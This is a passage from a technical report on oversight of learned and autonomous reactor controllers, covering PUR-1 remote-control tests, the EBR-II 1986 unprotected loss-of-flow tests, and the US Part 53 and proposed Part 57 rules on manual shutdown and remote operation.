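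The magnet circuit in the 2017 application has no contact for the testbed's actuator, so the auxiliary rod might keep moving after a trip. The rod's worth therefore has to be smaller than the shutdown margin with one shim-safety rod stuck out. The rod must also not distort the readings of the neutron instruments. Purdue University found that changes in the shape of the neutron population did not significantly affect the instruments' calibration, but it wrote this when no experimental facility at PUR-1 had a control function.

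### Delays and lost data

A remote controller always acts on slightly old readings. In separate tests at PUR-1, sending up to 2,000 encrypted signals from the reactor to the twin took about 390 milliseconds on average. The plant updates its data once a second, which leaves about 610 milliseconds for calculation. Theos and colleagues found that the models estimating power and reactivity always finished in time. Drawing a three-dimensional map of the neutron population, which the controller does not need, sometimes took too long.

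Those figures cover only the outward journey. If the return journey also took 390 milliseconds, the controller would have 220 milliseconds left. The July loop ran between Indiana, Idaho and Virginia, and neither account gives its delay. A second's delay matters little for a small auxiliary rod, because power grows by less than 2% in that time at a period of 55 seconds. At a period of 0.9 seconds it would triple, so the permissible delay depends on how much reactivity the controller can add.

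The neutron instruments respond within tens of milliseconds and trip the reactor locally by opening their contacts in the magnet circuit, whether or not the link to Idaho is working.

When readings go missing, the twin can use a Kalman filter, a program that normally corrects a model's prediction with each new measurement. Until readings return, the filter continues with the prediction alone, and a conventional controller can use this estimate instead of the measured power. Theos and colleagues show how the conventional and predictive controllers respond when bursts of data are lost while the target power is changing, but they do not show the same test for the learned controller.

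The estimate becomes less reliable the longer an outage lasts, because nothing corrects its errors. As a rough guide, the complete twin's predictions differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average over two cycles between shutdown and 65% power. An error of that size at full power would be almost as large as the margin before a setback. It would be sensible to program the testbed's own computer to stop the rod, or return it to a safe position, after a few missed commands.

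The filter also raises an alarm when a reading differs too much from the prediction. One threshold in the paper gives a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check. With one check a second, this would produce about 180 false alarms an hour, so the system has to look for a run of alarms before it treats them as evidence of a fault or an attack. An operator who had to judge each alarm separately would soon ignore them, as the operators at Salem did with an unreliable panel.

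The testbed's ultrasonic sensor, which measures the auxiliary rod's position, picked up reflections from nearby objects and gave false readings. The team moved the sensor and averaged its measurements. A false reading could lead the controller to make poor adjustments, but the rod's worth would limit their effect on reactivity.

### What the experiment did not test

Idaho National Laboratory describes steady operation with small adjustments. It reports no fault that required a trip and no deliberately harmful command from the learned controller. The evidence that the trip would work therefore comes from the circuit and Purdue's routine tests. A stronger experiment would have the controller move the auxiliary rod in the worst possible way, then test separately whether the automatic trip and each button stopped the reactor.

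PUR-1 is also an easy reactor to protect. Its decay heat just after a trip from 10 kW is at most about 700 watts, and the pool cools the fuel without pumps. The most serious accident in its safety analysis is damage to a fuel plate during handling, which no trip could prevent. The same controller error could cause much higher temperatures and pressures in a power reactor.

The greatest difference is how much reactivity the controller needs. A small auxiliary rod is enough to smooth out fluctuations. In the Westinghouse example, the change in fuel temperature between zero and full power is worth about 0.01, which is more than β. A controller that takes such a reactor through its whole power range must command at least that much reactivity, so giving it a weak rod can't make it harmless. The limit must instead come from the speed of the drives, the protection system, or reserving the shutdown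 rods. The worked safety analysis later examines such a case.

Operators or a conventional controller could make large power changes with the main rods, while a learned controller makes small adjustments with a rod of limited reactivity worth. This would give up some of the benefit of autonomy, but the safety case for the learned controller could stay almost as simple as at PUR-1.

### Learned controllers in simulation

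Researchers have given learned controllers larger tasks in simulations, usually without a protection system. In *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Radaideh, Tunkle and colleagues used a fast approximation of the reactor model to train programs to position control drums, which are cylinders at the edge of the core that rotate to move an absorber toward or away from the fuel. The programs learned to choose positions that kept the core critical and the power even across its six sections as the fuel aged. They only had to find suitable resting positions, so the study did not test what would happen if a drum turned too far or too fast.

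In 2025, members of the same University of Michigan group studied load following, in which a reactor changes its power to match demand. They modeled the reactor using point kinetics with feedback from temperature and xenon. The learned controllers followed short changes more closely than a conventional loop, but the conventional loop was more accurate over 300 minutes, when xenon has more influence. The group left detailed simulations and hardware experiments for later. They judged the controllers by how closely power followed demand, which does not show whether a trip would stop a bad command in time.

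The project that Chatzidakis leads aims to test its semi-autonomous design at PUR-1 and on a microreactor design from the University of New Mexico. The tests include load following and false sensor readings. Chatzidakis warns that a shortage of data from abnormal conditions can limit how well the programs detect them. Learned controllers in general have this problem, because their training data contains the fewest examples of the situations where errors matter most.

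In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small language model with 360 million parameters. The model receives the starting and target power of a simulated pressurized-water reactor and outputs six numbers: a position, a time and a speed for each of two groups of rods. The simulator carries out the command and calculates the final power.

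The team trained versions on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated examples and tested each on 2,000 new cases.

| Training examples | Within 1% of target | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

More data helped. With 100,000 examples, every medium or large power change ended within 5% of the target, but some small ones did not. A simple proportional rule met the same tolerance in 40.7% of cases, and a version with six settings for different power changes did so in 75.8%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that neither rule represents the best conventional control.

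The paper also reports a worst error of under 2% for the largest version. That cannot be right, because 53 of that version's 2,000 runs missed the target by more than 5%. The success rates are more reliable because they come from direct counts.

The model issues a single command and gets no feedback while the power changes, so it cannot correct an error during the change. Every test began with the two groups of rods in the same positions. The authors state that the work does not cover abnormal operation, faulty sensors or the uncertainty in the model's outputs. They describe the model as one component of a system with separate checks and several layers of protection, not as a safety solution by itself.

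The test procedure did not include a trip. The simulator ran each command to a fixed end point, and only the final power counted. A command that sent power far above the target and brought it back in time would have scored as a success, even though a real protection system might have tripped the reactor. Recording the peak power and the fastest rise in each run would make the results much more useful to a safety analyst.

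The model also moved the second group of rods alone in 76% of cases, though such commands made up only 30% of its training examples. This may be a sensible way to reach a target power. Over many power changes, however, favoring one group would determine where the rods are when the reactor trips, and the tests did not examine the effect on the shutdown margin.

Even the perfect score at 10% does not rule out frequent errors. With no failures in 2,000 runs, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.0015 per power change. A reactor that changed power every hour could miss its target by more than 10% up to 13 times a year. Canadian practice allowed one serious failure of the process systems every three years. To show that the controller met that standard with this kind of test, the team would need about 79,000 runs without such a miss, in conditions that matched the real plant's.

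## EBR-II, 1986: a reactor that lowered its own power without a trip

At PUR-1, a fast trip and a weak auxiliary rod limit what a learned controller can do. The strongest technical case for relying less on trips comes from Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor that Argonne National Laboratory ran in Idaho from 1964 to 1994. On 3 April 1986, three weeks before the Chernobyl accident, its staff stopped the coolant pumps at full power. That afternoon they restarted the reactor and cut off its heat removal. The control rods did not move in either test, yet power fell almost to zero and the fuel survived. According to *Decay Heat Removal and Dynamic Plant Testing at EBR-II* (Singer, Planchon and colleagues, 1985), specialists had thought until shortly before then that such faults would wreck the core.

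EBR-II produced up to 62.5 MW of heat and about 20 MW of electricity. Its core, two main pumps and heat exchanger stood in a tank of about 340 cubic metres of liquid sodium at 371°C. The pumps pushed sodium up through the core, where it warmed by about 100°C, then through the heat exchanger and back into the tank. A secondary sodium loop carried the heat to the steam generators.

### The morning test: no pumps

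Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987) report in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* that the staff bypassed only the trips that normally respond to a loss of flow. In their place, the staff armed a special trip that would act if two of four temperature readings in an instrumented fuel assembly rose too high. They also cut the power to the control rod motors, so that the rods could still trip but could not move in any other way. A computer monitored the pumps and would have dropped one rod if the pumps had slowed too quickly. These preparations were more careful than a popular account from Idaho National Laboratory suggests when it describes operators taking the shutdown systems out of service.

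The staff then switched off the main pumps and the secondary pump to simulate a loss of all outside power. A small auxiliary pump kept running on a battery. The main pumps took about 95 seconds to stop. After that, most of the flow came from natural circulation, in which hot sodium rises and cooler sodium sinks.

Chang, Mohr and colleagues report in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II* that core temperatures peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell, while fission power declined steadily towards zero. Sackett, the engineer who planned much of the test programme, puts the hottest coolant at about 700°C in *Dr. John Sackett*. It was about 480°C in normal operation, and sodium boils at about 890°C. The special trip was never needed. Sumner and Moisseytsev report in *Simulations of the EBR-II Tests SHRT-17 and SHRT-45R* that total power was around 5% in the second half of the test. Much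 of that would have been decay heat.

The fuel cladding, the steel tube around each fuel pin, came closer to its limits. *LMR Design to Facilitate Control* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1989) gives a peak of about 800°C for the hottest cladding, inferred from coolant measurements. That is close to the pre-test prediction of 802°C, which included an allowance for uncertainty, so the true peak may have been lower. *Modeling EBR-II Loss of Flow and Loss of Heat Sink without SCRAM* (Talley, 2006) gives a calculated value of 679°C, but for the instrumented assembly, not the hottest one.

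Either way, 800°C was above the 715°C that EBR-II normally allowed in an expected disturbance. Before the test, the staff heated fuel in furnaces to find how long it could withstand higher temperatures, then ran a test assembly hot in the reactor until its cladding failed. The cladding failed later than the furnace data predicted, releasing some gas but doing no wider harm. The staff used this evidence to extend the limit for the test. Argonne National Laboratory's *ETTD*, a database of the EBR-II experiments, records no sign of fuel failure afterwards.

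The peak depended heavily on how slowly the pumps stopped. Planchon and colleagues list predictions for three tests from full power and flow:

| Time for the main pumps to stop | Predicted peak cladding temperature |
|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 604°C |
| 300 seconds | 672°C |
| 95 seconds | 802°C |

To achieve the 95-second coastdown, the staff rebuilt the pump controls so that each pump stayed connected to its motor-generator set, whose spinning mass kept it turning for longer. If both pumps had stopped much faster at high power, the reactor would have needed the special trip to stay within its limits. The test therefore relied on this inertia as well as on the physics of the core.

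### The afternoon test: nowhere for the heat to go

For the second test, the staff left the main pumps running and switched off the secondary pump. They reversed its voltage to hold back natural circulation and stopped the emergency coolers from opening automatically. The secondary flow practically ceased within about three minutes, so the core was heating the pool with almost no way for the heat to leave.

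This test was much gentler. At full power, the pool's 340 cubic metres of sodium warms by only about 10°C a minute. As the pool warmed, hotter sodium entered the core and power fell, coming close to zero by the time the inlet temperature had risen by about 42°C. The hottest coolant never exceeded its starting temperature, because the core added less heat as the incoming sodium got hotter. No reading reached a trip setpoint, so the staff did not have to bypass any trips.

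### How heating lowers the power

The fall in reactivity that follows from heating or expansion of the core, with no signal or moving control equipment, is called passive feedback. In the morning test it worked as follows:

1. The pumps slowed, so the sodium spent longer in the core and left it hotter.
2. The hotter sodium heated the steel of the fuel assemblies and the structures around them. The steel expanded, which made the core slightly larger and less dense.
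3. More neutrons escaped through the edges of the core instead of causing fissions.
4. Reactivity became negative, and power fell.
5. With less power, the sodium cooled again, until heat production matched the heat that the remaining flow could carry away.

In the afternoon, the process began with hotter sodium entering the core and expanding the grid that supports the fuel.

The 1989 paper by Planchon and colleagues describes slow changes of this kind with one equation:

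δρ = A δP + B δ(P/F) + C δTᵢ

P is power and F is coolant flow, both as fractions of their full values. Tᵢ is the temperature of the sodium entering the core, and δ means a change. All three coefficients are negative, so reactivity falls when power, the ratio of power to flow, or the inlet temperature rises. For EBR-II, A and B together came to about −0.28β, and C to about −0.007β per degree Celsius. A was between a tenth and a quarter of B.

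When the reactor settles at a new steady power with its rods still, δρ is zero. In the afternoon test the flow stayed at its full value, so the inlet temperature needed to bring the power from full to zero is

0.28β / 0.007β ≈ 40°C

which agrees well with the measured 42°C.

The equation also explains why temperatures came back down that morning. If natural circulation settles at 5% of full flow and the inlet temperature does not change, P/F ends up between 1.09 and 1.23 times its original value, depending on the ratio of A to B. Power is then about 5% or 6% of full power, and the sodium leaves the core only 10 to 25°C hotter than before the test. The equation does not cover the peak at 90 seconds, because temperatures were changing too quickly.

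### Why the fuel was metal

As the fuel cools, it captures fewer neutrons (the Doppler effect), which returns some of the reactivity that expansion removed. The amount returned depends mainly on how hot the fuel was at the start.

EBR-II's fuel ran only a little hotter than the sodium because it was a uranium alloy, which conducts heat well, in pins 3.3 millimetres thick. In Talley's calculation of the afternoon test, the highest fuel temperature is 65°C above the highest cladding temperature. Most power reactors use uranium oxide, which conducts heat poorly, so the centre of the fuel is often more than 1,000°C hotter than the coolant. When power falls in an oxide core, the fuel cools much more and adds back much more reactivity, so the coolant must stay hotter for longer to hold the power down. Sackett warns that the sodium in such a core could boil, which would add still more reactivity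 and probably lead to a severe power surge.

Reactors with oxide fuel can also shut down passively. The Fast Flux Test Facility in Washington State, a larger sodium-cooled reactor with oxide fuel, survived a loss of flow without a trip. But that test started from half power, and special gas-filled assemblies let more neutrons escape when the pumps stopped.

### What a moving rod could have done

The staff cut the power to the rod motors because a rod that added reactivity during the morning test could "easily overpower" the passive feedback and make the core too hot, as Planchon and colleagues found in their safety analysis. The normal high-power trip would not have prevented this, because its setpoint was chosen for full flow. With the pumps off, a rise from 5% to 50% power could overheat the fuel while staying well below that setpoint.

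The 1989 paper puts a figure on this limit. At full power, only about half of the 0.28β could enter the core before the fuel exceeded its approved temperatures. That was about a fifth of the worth of one control rod, which makes the whole rod worth roughly 0.7β. If flow and inlet temperature stay constant, the equation gives these results:

| Reactivity added at full power | Power once feedback has balanced it |
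|---|---|
| 0.04β | 114% |
| 0.14β | 150% |
| 0.7β (one whole rod) | 350% |

The last figure is only a rough guide, because the equation is meant for small changes and the fuel would suffer damage before power rose that far. But it shows that feedback cancels added reactivity only once the core is hot enough, and that each further addition requires a hotter core. A controller that keeps adding reactivity can therefore heat the core until the fuel fails.

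A controller can work against the feedback even when it is not faulty. EBR-II had an automatic rod drive that held power at a set level. If the drive had been on when the pumps stopped, it would have detected the falling power and moved a rod to raise it again. An autonomous controller rewarded for following a power target could do the same.

Argonne's remedy was to limit the reactivity the automatic drive could add. The 1989 analysis set the limit at 0.04β above what full power required and assumed that the drive added all 0.04β during a loss of flow. It predicted no cladding failure or sodium boiling. PUR-1's weak auxiliary rod provides the same kind of protection, but EBR-II produced several thousand times as much power.

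A rod this weak cannot change the power very far. In tests in November 1987, the staff therefore controlled EBR-II with its rods switched off. They lowered power from 96% to about 50% by raising the inlet temperature from 363 to 383°C, then brought it back by drawing more steam for the turbine. In another test, they changed power by varying the speed of the main pumps. A controller could therefore follow demand over a wide range without commanding much reactivity directly.

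This moves some of the risk to the pumps and valves. For example, if the secondary pump accelerated uncontrollably to full speed, it would overcool the pool, and the colder sodium would raise the reactor's power. Planchon and colleagues predicted a rise of about 25%, limited by the capacity of the pump and the heat exchanger. Chang and colleagues considered this the worst controller failure they examined. At low power and flow, the failure could overheat the core if the automatic trip on outlet temperature also failed, though slowly enough for operators to intervene.

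### How far the result extends

Both tests used the same small core. A small core loses a larger share of its neutrons through its edges than a large one, which makes its feedback stronger. Argonne's calculations suggested that large metal-fuelled reactors would also shut down passively, but nobody has shown this by stopping the pumps of a large one at full power.

The argument for larger reactors therefore depends on computer models, and EBR-II provides unusually good data for testing them. Sumner and Moisseytsev took part in an international comparison in which 21 organizations from 11 countries simulated the morning test before they saw the measurements. Sumner and Moisseytsev's model predicted power reasonably well, particularly in the first half. It differed by about 40% from the measured flow in the smaller of the two coolant streams feeding the core, though flowmeters are unreliable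 at low flow. *BOP-301 and BOP-302R*, a later Argonne report, examined the loss-of-heat-removal tests, partly because the main pumps had kept running and the flow measurements were more certain.

Feedback can also change as fuel burns or operators rearrange the core. Before the final tests, the staff made small, harmless disturbances to measure how reactivity changed with power, flow and inlet temperature. Planchon and colleagues found that these measurements predicted the results of the full tests very reliably. Plant owners could repeat the measurements after each refuelling, which would check the feedback much more directly than the partial tests that CANDU operators have to use check gadolinium injection.

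### Fewer automatic trips

Based on the tests, Argonne's engineers proposed making feedback the first line of defence against cooling failures, with a much simpler trip system as the backup. This could also avoid some needless trips. On 25 March 1987, friction in one of EBR-II's main pumps, probably caused by sodium oxide, reduced the flow, and the reactor tripped automatically. The pump later freed itself. Simulations showed that the reactor could have stayed within its temperature limits without the trip if the secondary pump had held the inlet temperature constant. With the secondary flow unchanged, as it was that day, the outlet temperature would have risen by 17°C and caused a trip anyway.

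There is a strong case that a reactor like EBR-II does not need a prompt trip after a loss of flow or heat removal, provided that the pumps slow gradually and nothing adds reactivity. The case is much weaker for faults that begin in the control system, which an autonomous controller makes more likely. Whether the law would accept a reactor without a prompt trip is a separate question.

### What the manual trip is still for

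Passive feedback brings power into balance with heat removal, but it doesn't give the operators a way to turn the reactor off. They could reduce power by stopping the secondary pump, as in the afternoon test, but this would take several minutes and leave the pool hotter. The reduction would also be temporary, because the reactivity lost as the inlet warmed by 42°C would return as the pool cooled. With the rods still in their old positions, the reactor could climb back to full power. A trip removes reactivity whether the core is hot or cold. Operators need to be able to do this before they refuel the reactor, repair a sodium leak or leave the building during a fire.

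Operators also need manual shutdown when they no longer trust the controller. EBR-II's preparations included a way for staff to cut power to the rod motors without tripping the reactor. A similar switch could be useful here, because it would prevent an autonomous controller from adding reactivity with the rods and leave feedback to deal with many cooling faults. Operators could then press the trip button to make the core subcritical. Both the switch and the button should work without the controller's software.

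Strong feedback can also give the operator several minutes to act instead of seconds, which makes a manual trip more likely to succeed. This lowers m in the formula for two trip paths and makes the operator a more credible backup to the automatic trip.

Much of this depends on the reactor's design. Westinghouse's eVinci microreactor, for example, has no coolant pumps to fail. Sealed tubes called heat pipes carry heat out of its solid graphite core as sodium evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the other. Heat removal can still fail, and the power should then fall as the core heats up. However, graphite slows the neutrons in eVinci, and much of its feedback comes from the Doppler effect in the fuel, an effect that worked against the shutdown at EBR-II. The EBR-II measurements therefore cannot replace tests of eVinci's own core.

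Control drums set eVinci's power. The reactor is meant to run for years without refuelling, so a new core needs enough spare reactivity to make up for the fuel it will burn. Fixed absorbers can offset part of this reactivity, but the drums must offset the rest. If an autonomous controller could turn the drums all the way, it might add far more reactivity than feedback could safely absorb. Mechanical stops could limit the drums' travel to what the next few weeks of operation require, and staff could reset the stops periodically. Without such a limit, eVinci would still need a prompt trip to protect it from its controller, even if it coped well with a loss of cooling.

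## The United States rules of 2026 for remote and autonomous reactors

Two sets of United States rules, Part 53 and the proposed Part 57, allow for reactors whose operators are not in a control room. They also bear on whether the law would accept a reactor that relied on passive feedback instead of a prompt trip, which the EBR-II tests left open.

Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, and is open to commercial reactors of any type. Part 57 is for microreactors, such as eVinci, and for other reactors whose accidents would do similarly little harm. Developers may still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52.

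The NRC published the proposed Part 57 on 1 May 2026. NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) gives 23 November 2026 as the president's deadline for the final rule. On 22 October the NRC finalized a different rule, on using data from government demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes it as the first major change to the reactor rules finalized under the president's order. Part 57 was therefore still a proposal a month before its deadline, and the final text may differ from the May version described here.

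### From a fixed crew to a staffing plan

Part 50, which covers most of today's plants, allows only licensed operators to manipulate the controls. One of them must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, with a senior operator in the control room. Section 50.54(m) also requires a minimum crew of two senior operators and two operators for one running reactor with its own control room. If a plant needs five crews to cover every shift, it must employ 20 licensed people, whether the reactor produces 1,000 MW or 5 MW.

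These rules keep a person within a few steps of the manual trip. Under Part 53, the applicant instead proposes a staffing plan for the NRC to approve. Section 53.730 (eCFR, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*) also requires the applicant to explain how people and automation will divide the work. The applicant must assign each safety function to human action, automation, active or passive equipment, or the plant's inherent characteristics.

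In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) notes that some designers want operators to also do other jobs around the site. These operators would sometimes be away from the control room and might not hear its alarms, so the NRC wants to review how they would work overall, not only the alarm panel.

The definition of automation in eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* covers any device or system that performs all or part of a function or task, so it includes both thermostats and learned controllers. Section 53.740, in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, prohibits "anyone" without an operator's licence from manipulating the controls, with a specific exception. Here "anyone" most naturally means people, not machines, because the rules provide for automation separately.

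If an emergency requires action that departs from a licence condition, a licensed operator of the appropriate grade, rather than the controller, must still approve it first.

One commenter described a hypothetical case in which a person without a licence orders a reactor into a preset mode and the machine carries out the change. The NRC replied that this may be permissible if the person does not operate the controls themselves and a licensed operator monitors the plant during any action that may affect reactivity.

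### Plants that do not rely on operators

Part 53 divides plants into two classes. A self-reliant-mitigation facility can handle the accidents in its safety analysis without help from people. Any other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility. The NRC decides whether a plant qualifies as self-reliant when it approves the operating licence, using five criteria in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*:

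- The plant meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to deal with accidents.
- The risk assessment shows that people do not have to act for the plant to meet the limits for each event it covers.
- No function required for safety relies on credited human action.
- The plant responds to these events only with features that human error could not credibly disable, and that people would not have to operate by hand if equipment failed.
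- Adequate defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, does not require any important human action.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, wanted a time limit, such as 72 hours, after which a self-reliant plant could rely on its operators. The NRC refused, so the plant must reach a defined end state without credited human action, however long that takes.

Under the criterion on human error, a plant would not qualify if an operator could credibly block an automatic trip by pressing the wrong button. The safest manual trip is therefore a control that can start a shutdown but cannot cancel one, as British and Canadian regulators also expect. The criterion does not cover errors by the controller. An analyst would have to treat those as possible causes of an accident and show that the safety features can handle them.

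In comments to the NRC, the company Hybrid Power Technologies complained that the rules concentrated on operators and did not address the automated nature of future reactors. The NRC replied that the key point was "not how autonomous the facility is" but whether its safety relies on the operator. A plant with a very capable controller is therefore interaction-dependent if someone has to open a valve after an accident, and a plant that people adjust by hand all day could be self-reliant if passive feedback and passive cooling protect it.

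The class also determines what kind of licence the operators need. The table is based on eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) and the NRC's replies.

| | Interaction-dependent plant | Self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's licence | Individual, issued by the NRC for six years | General, held by anyone who qualifies for the job |
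| Medical examination | Every two years | Not required by Part 53 |
| First licensing examination | NRC approves each one in advance | NRC approves the programme, not each examination |
| Later examinations | At least every 24 months | At an interval the owner proposes |

The holder of a general licence is called a generally licensed reactor operator. The owner reports these operators' names to the NRC once a year. For the proposed version of Part 53, the NRC estimated that using these operators would save a plant about $2 million.

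### The duty to provide a shutdown command

Operators in both classes must be able to stop the reactor. Section 53.730 requires the design to give them "the capability of immediately initiating a reactor shutdown from their location". Section 53.805 adds a training requirement for self-reliant plants, whose operators must be qualified to "initiate a reactor shutdown from necessary locations". The section does not specify which locations are necessary.

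The proposed rule applied the design requirement only to self-reliant plants. A commenter pointed out that operators at other plants might also work off-site. If such a plant could control its reactivity without human action, its designers might conclude they did not have to provide a shutdown command. The NRC agreed and extended the requirement to every plant under Part 53.

The shutdown command is therefore required even at a self-reliant plant, where the safety analysis cannot rely on it. The older standards' arguments about unforeseen events and operators' responsibility still apply to such a plant.

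The wording is looser than the clause on manual initiation in IEEE 603. "Immediately" describes how soon the operator can start the shutdown, not how fast the reactor must stop. Taken alone, the paragraph might allow motors to drive the rods in slowly. It also does not specify how the command must reach the rods. A touchscreen button could send a message to the autonomous controller, which would then lower the rods. The operator would have a shutdown command, but it would fail whenever the controller failed.

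Sections 53.730, 53.740, 53.800 and 53.805 do not require an independent channel or diverse equipment for the shutdown command. But Part 53 does require defence in depth, which it defines as two or more independent and redundant layers, so that the plant never relies on only one. The definition includes diverse safety functions as a possible measure. An NRC reviewer could use this requirement to challenge a design that sends the shutdown command through the controller, especially if a controller fault is the reason for shutting down. However, the NRC states that Part 53 does not require a specific approach to defence in depth, so the result may vary between applications.

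Remote operators also need to know whether the shutdown worked. Section 53.730 requires direct indication of whether safety equipment is in the right state and automatic indication when someone has bypassed a safety system. A remote operator should also see the rod positions and the neutron count, because confirmation that the command arrived would not reveal a partial trip like the one at Browns Ferry.

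### Who can refuse a demand for power

Part 53 permits load following, which it defines as a plant automatically changing its output in response to instructions or signals from outside. At least one of the following must be able to refuse a demand immediately if it could threaten safe operation or if the condition of the equipment rules it out:

- An automatic protection system with more cautious setpoints than those the safety analysis relies on
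- An automated control system
- A licensed operator

The second option allows the same program to follow demand and check whether each demand is safe. If the program underestimates how much xenon is in the core, for example, it may accept an unsafe demand. The option does not require that anyone be able to stop the program, although the ordinary trip setpoints still apply.

A protection system with cautious setpoints is a better check on an autonomous controller, provided that the two are independent. Suppose the safety analysis relies on a trip at 118% power, but the trip is set at 108% for load following. A demand that drives the reactor towards 110% would then shut it down well before the analysed limit. But the system detects a bad demand only when the plant begins to respond. A very fast rise from 40% to 90% would never reach the power setpoint, so the system also needs a limit on the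 rate of change.

Part 50 allows equipment other than the controls that may affect reactivity, such as a coolant pump, to be used only if an operator at the controls knows and consents. Part 53 requires only that a licensed operator monitor the plant while such equipment is used, and it waives this requirement during load following. Self-reliant plants must still have enough operators to monitor their reactors continually.

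The waiver depends on where the instruction to change power comes from. Under the waiver, a Part 53 plant could change power automatically in response to an instruction from the grid, by adjusting its pumps and steam flow as EBR-II's staff did. If the plant's own controller changed power for some other reason, that would not be load following, and the monitoring rule would seem to apply. A plant owner would need to record why the controller made each change to show which rule applied.

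### When the link fails

None of the four sections specifically covers the loss of communication between a plant and a remote operator, but two of their requirements are relevant. The operator must be able to start a shutdown from wherever they are, and a self-reliant plant's staffing must allow continual monitoring. A remote operator can neither start a shutdown nor monitor the plant while the link is down, so the plant needs another link, a qualified person on site or an automatic shutdown.

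An automatic shutdown can use the same fail-safe principle as the undervoltage coil in a trip breaker. The operator's station sends a regular signal, and a relay at the plant cuts the power holding up the rods if the signal stops. Pressing the shutdown button also stops the signal, so a broken cable trips the reactor instead of disabling the button.

Jamming this link can cause only a needless trip, but someone who imitates the signal could keep the reactor running after the operator has pressed the button. Plant equipment would therefore have to check that each signal is genuine and recent, which requires software or programmable logic. Designers would then have to consider common-cause failure again, particularly if the autonomous controller uses the same technology.

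A link that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If that time consists of 50 short interruptions, a reactor that trips at every one will trip about once a week. A second link with the same availability would reduce the expected time without any link to

0.001 × 0.001 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 32 seconds a year,

provided that the two fail independently. Two cables in the same trench would not.

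The plant could also wait before shutting down. The safety analysis for a self-reliant plant does not rely on operators, so a few minutes without contact with them would not invalidate it. But if the controller failed in an unexpected way during that time, operators might not notice. A reasonable compromise is to hold power steady, block all load changes and trip the reactor after a fixed delay. The timer should be separate from the controller, because a faulty controller might otherwise keep resetting it.

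Remote operation may also involve several reactors. The NRC notes that one operator may hold a licence for reactors in different places if the same company holds the licences for all of them. A faulty software update could disturb several of these reactors at once, and the operator might have little time to work out which to stop. A single button could stop them all without that delay, but pressing it by mistake would shut down every reactor and perhaps cut off the only power supply of several remote towns.

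### What Part 57 would require

A reactor would have to meet two entry criteria to use Part 57, and Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy (2026) explained them to the NRC's independent advisory committee in May in *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57*. First, design-basis accidents must not expose anyone in the unrestricted area to more than 1 rem, roughly what an American receives from natural background radiation in three years. Second, each reactor may contain at most 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium, though there is no limit on its power.

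The design must also have six attributes, which concern reactivity, heat removal, retention of fission products, shielding, radioactive effluents and security. For reactivity, the design must control power in normal operation and have net negative feedback when power rises. It must provide for rapid "insertion of reactivity control devices to immediately shut down the reactor", and keep the reactor safely shut down in an accident.

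Negative feedback and rapid shutdown are separate requirements, so a reactor that reduced its own power when the pumps stopped, as EBR-II did, would still need fast-acting rods, drums or similar devices.

The attribute does not specify what triggers the devices, so by itself it requires neither a manual trip nor an independent or diverse channel. Dickson and colleagues list a separate duty to build human-system interface requirements into the plant's design, and a requirement for an operator's shutdown command would naturally belong under that duty.

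| | Part 50 and its standards | Part 53, sections 53.730, 53.740, 53.800 and 53.805 | Proposed Part 57, entry criteria and reactivity attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual shutdown | Required by IEEE 279 or IEEE 603 | Required from the operator's location | Not specified |
| Independent channel | Protection must be independent of control | Not specified | Not specified |
| Diverse equipment | Required to the extent practical | Not specified | Not specified |
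| Loss of a remote link | Operators are on site | Not specified | Not specified |

Part 57 would also remove one legal basis for the manual trip, because it would not incorporate IEEE 603 or the other codes and standards in section 50.55a of the NRC's rules. Applicants would propose and justify suitable ones. They could still choose IEEE 603, and the NRC would be sensible to ask for a good reason if they did not.

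Applicants could also propose their own definitions of some terms, including "safety-related", if their safety analysis supported the change. A narrow definition might exclude the remote shutdown link. The owner could then face weaker requirements for building and testing the link, even though operators would depend on it if they lost confidence in the controller.

The NRC proposal would let applicants specify features for monitoring and running a reactor from outside the site boundary, and for "autonomous performance of operations and safety functions". Applicants would have to cover these features in their safety analysis. NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a summary for the public, also describes them as features applicants may include. Allowing these features does not yet set a standard for judging them, and the NRC asked for comments on both remote and autonomous operation.

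The reference to safety functions could simply mean ordinary automatic trips, which already perform a safety function without human action. It would be more worrying if an applicant used the reference to justify a single autonomous system to both run and protect the reactor.

Part 57 would use a simpler test than Part 53 to decide what kind of licence operators need. If the reactor can stay below the 1 rem limit without operator action, it would be an operator-independent facility and its operators would need only a general licence. Part 53 considers both what operators have to do and the harm they might do by mistake, while Part 57, as Dickson and colleagues summarize it, considers only what they have to do.

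### The argument over flexibility

The Breakthrough Institute, a research organization that supports nuclear power, argues that the older licensing system developed around large light-water reactors, whose complex safety systems and potentially serious accidents justify extensive review. A small reactor that could release far less radioactive material may not need the same review. Several groups and companies that met with or wrote to the NRC wanted a process closer to the one for research reactors.

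The NRC estimates that Part 57 would save it and the industry between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on how much it discounts future savings. It hopes to issue an operating licence within 6 to 12 months of accepting a complete application. Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh as saying that "regulatory uncertainty is capital risk". Jeremy Bowen, who heads the NRC's new office for advanced reactors, compares the risk of these reactors to that of research and test reactors.

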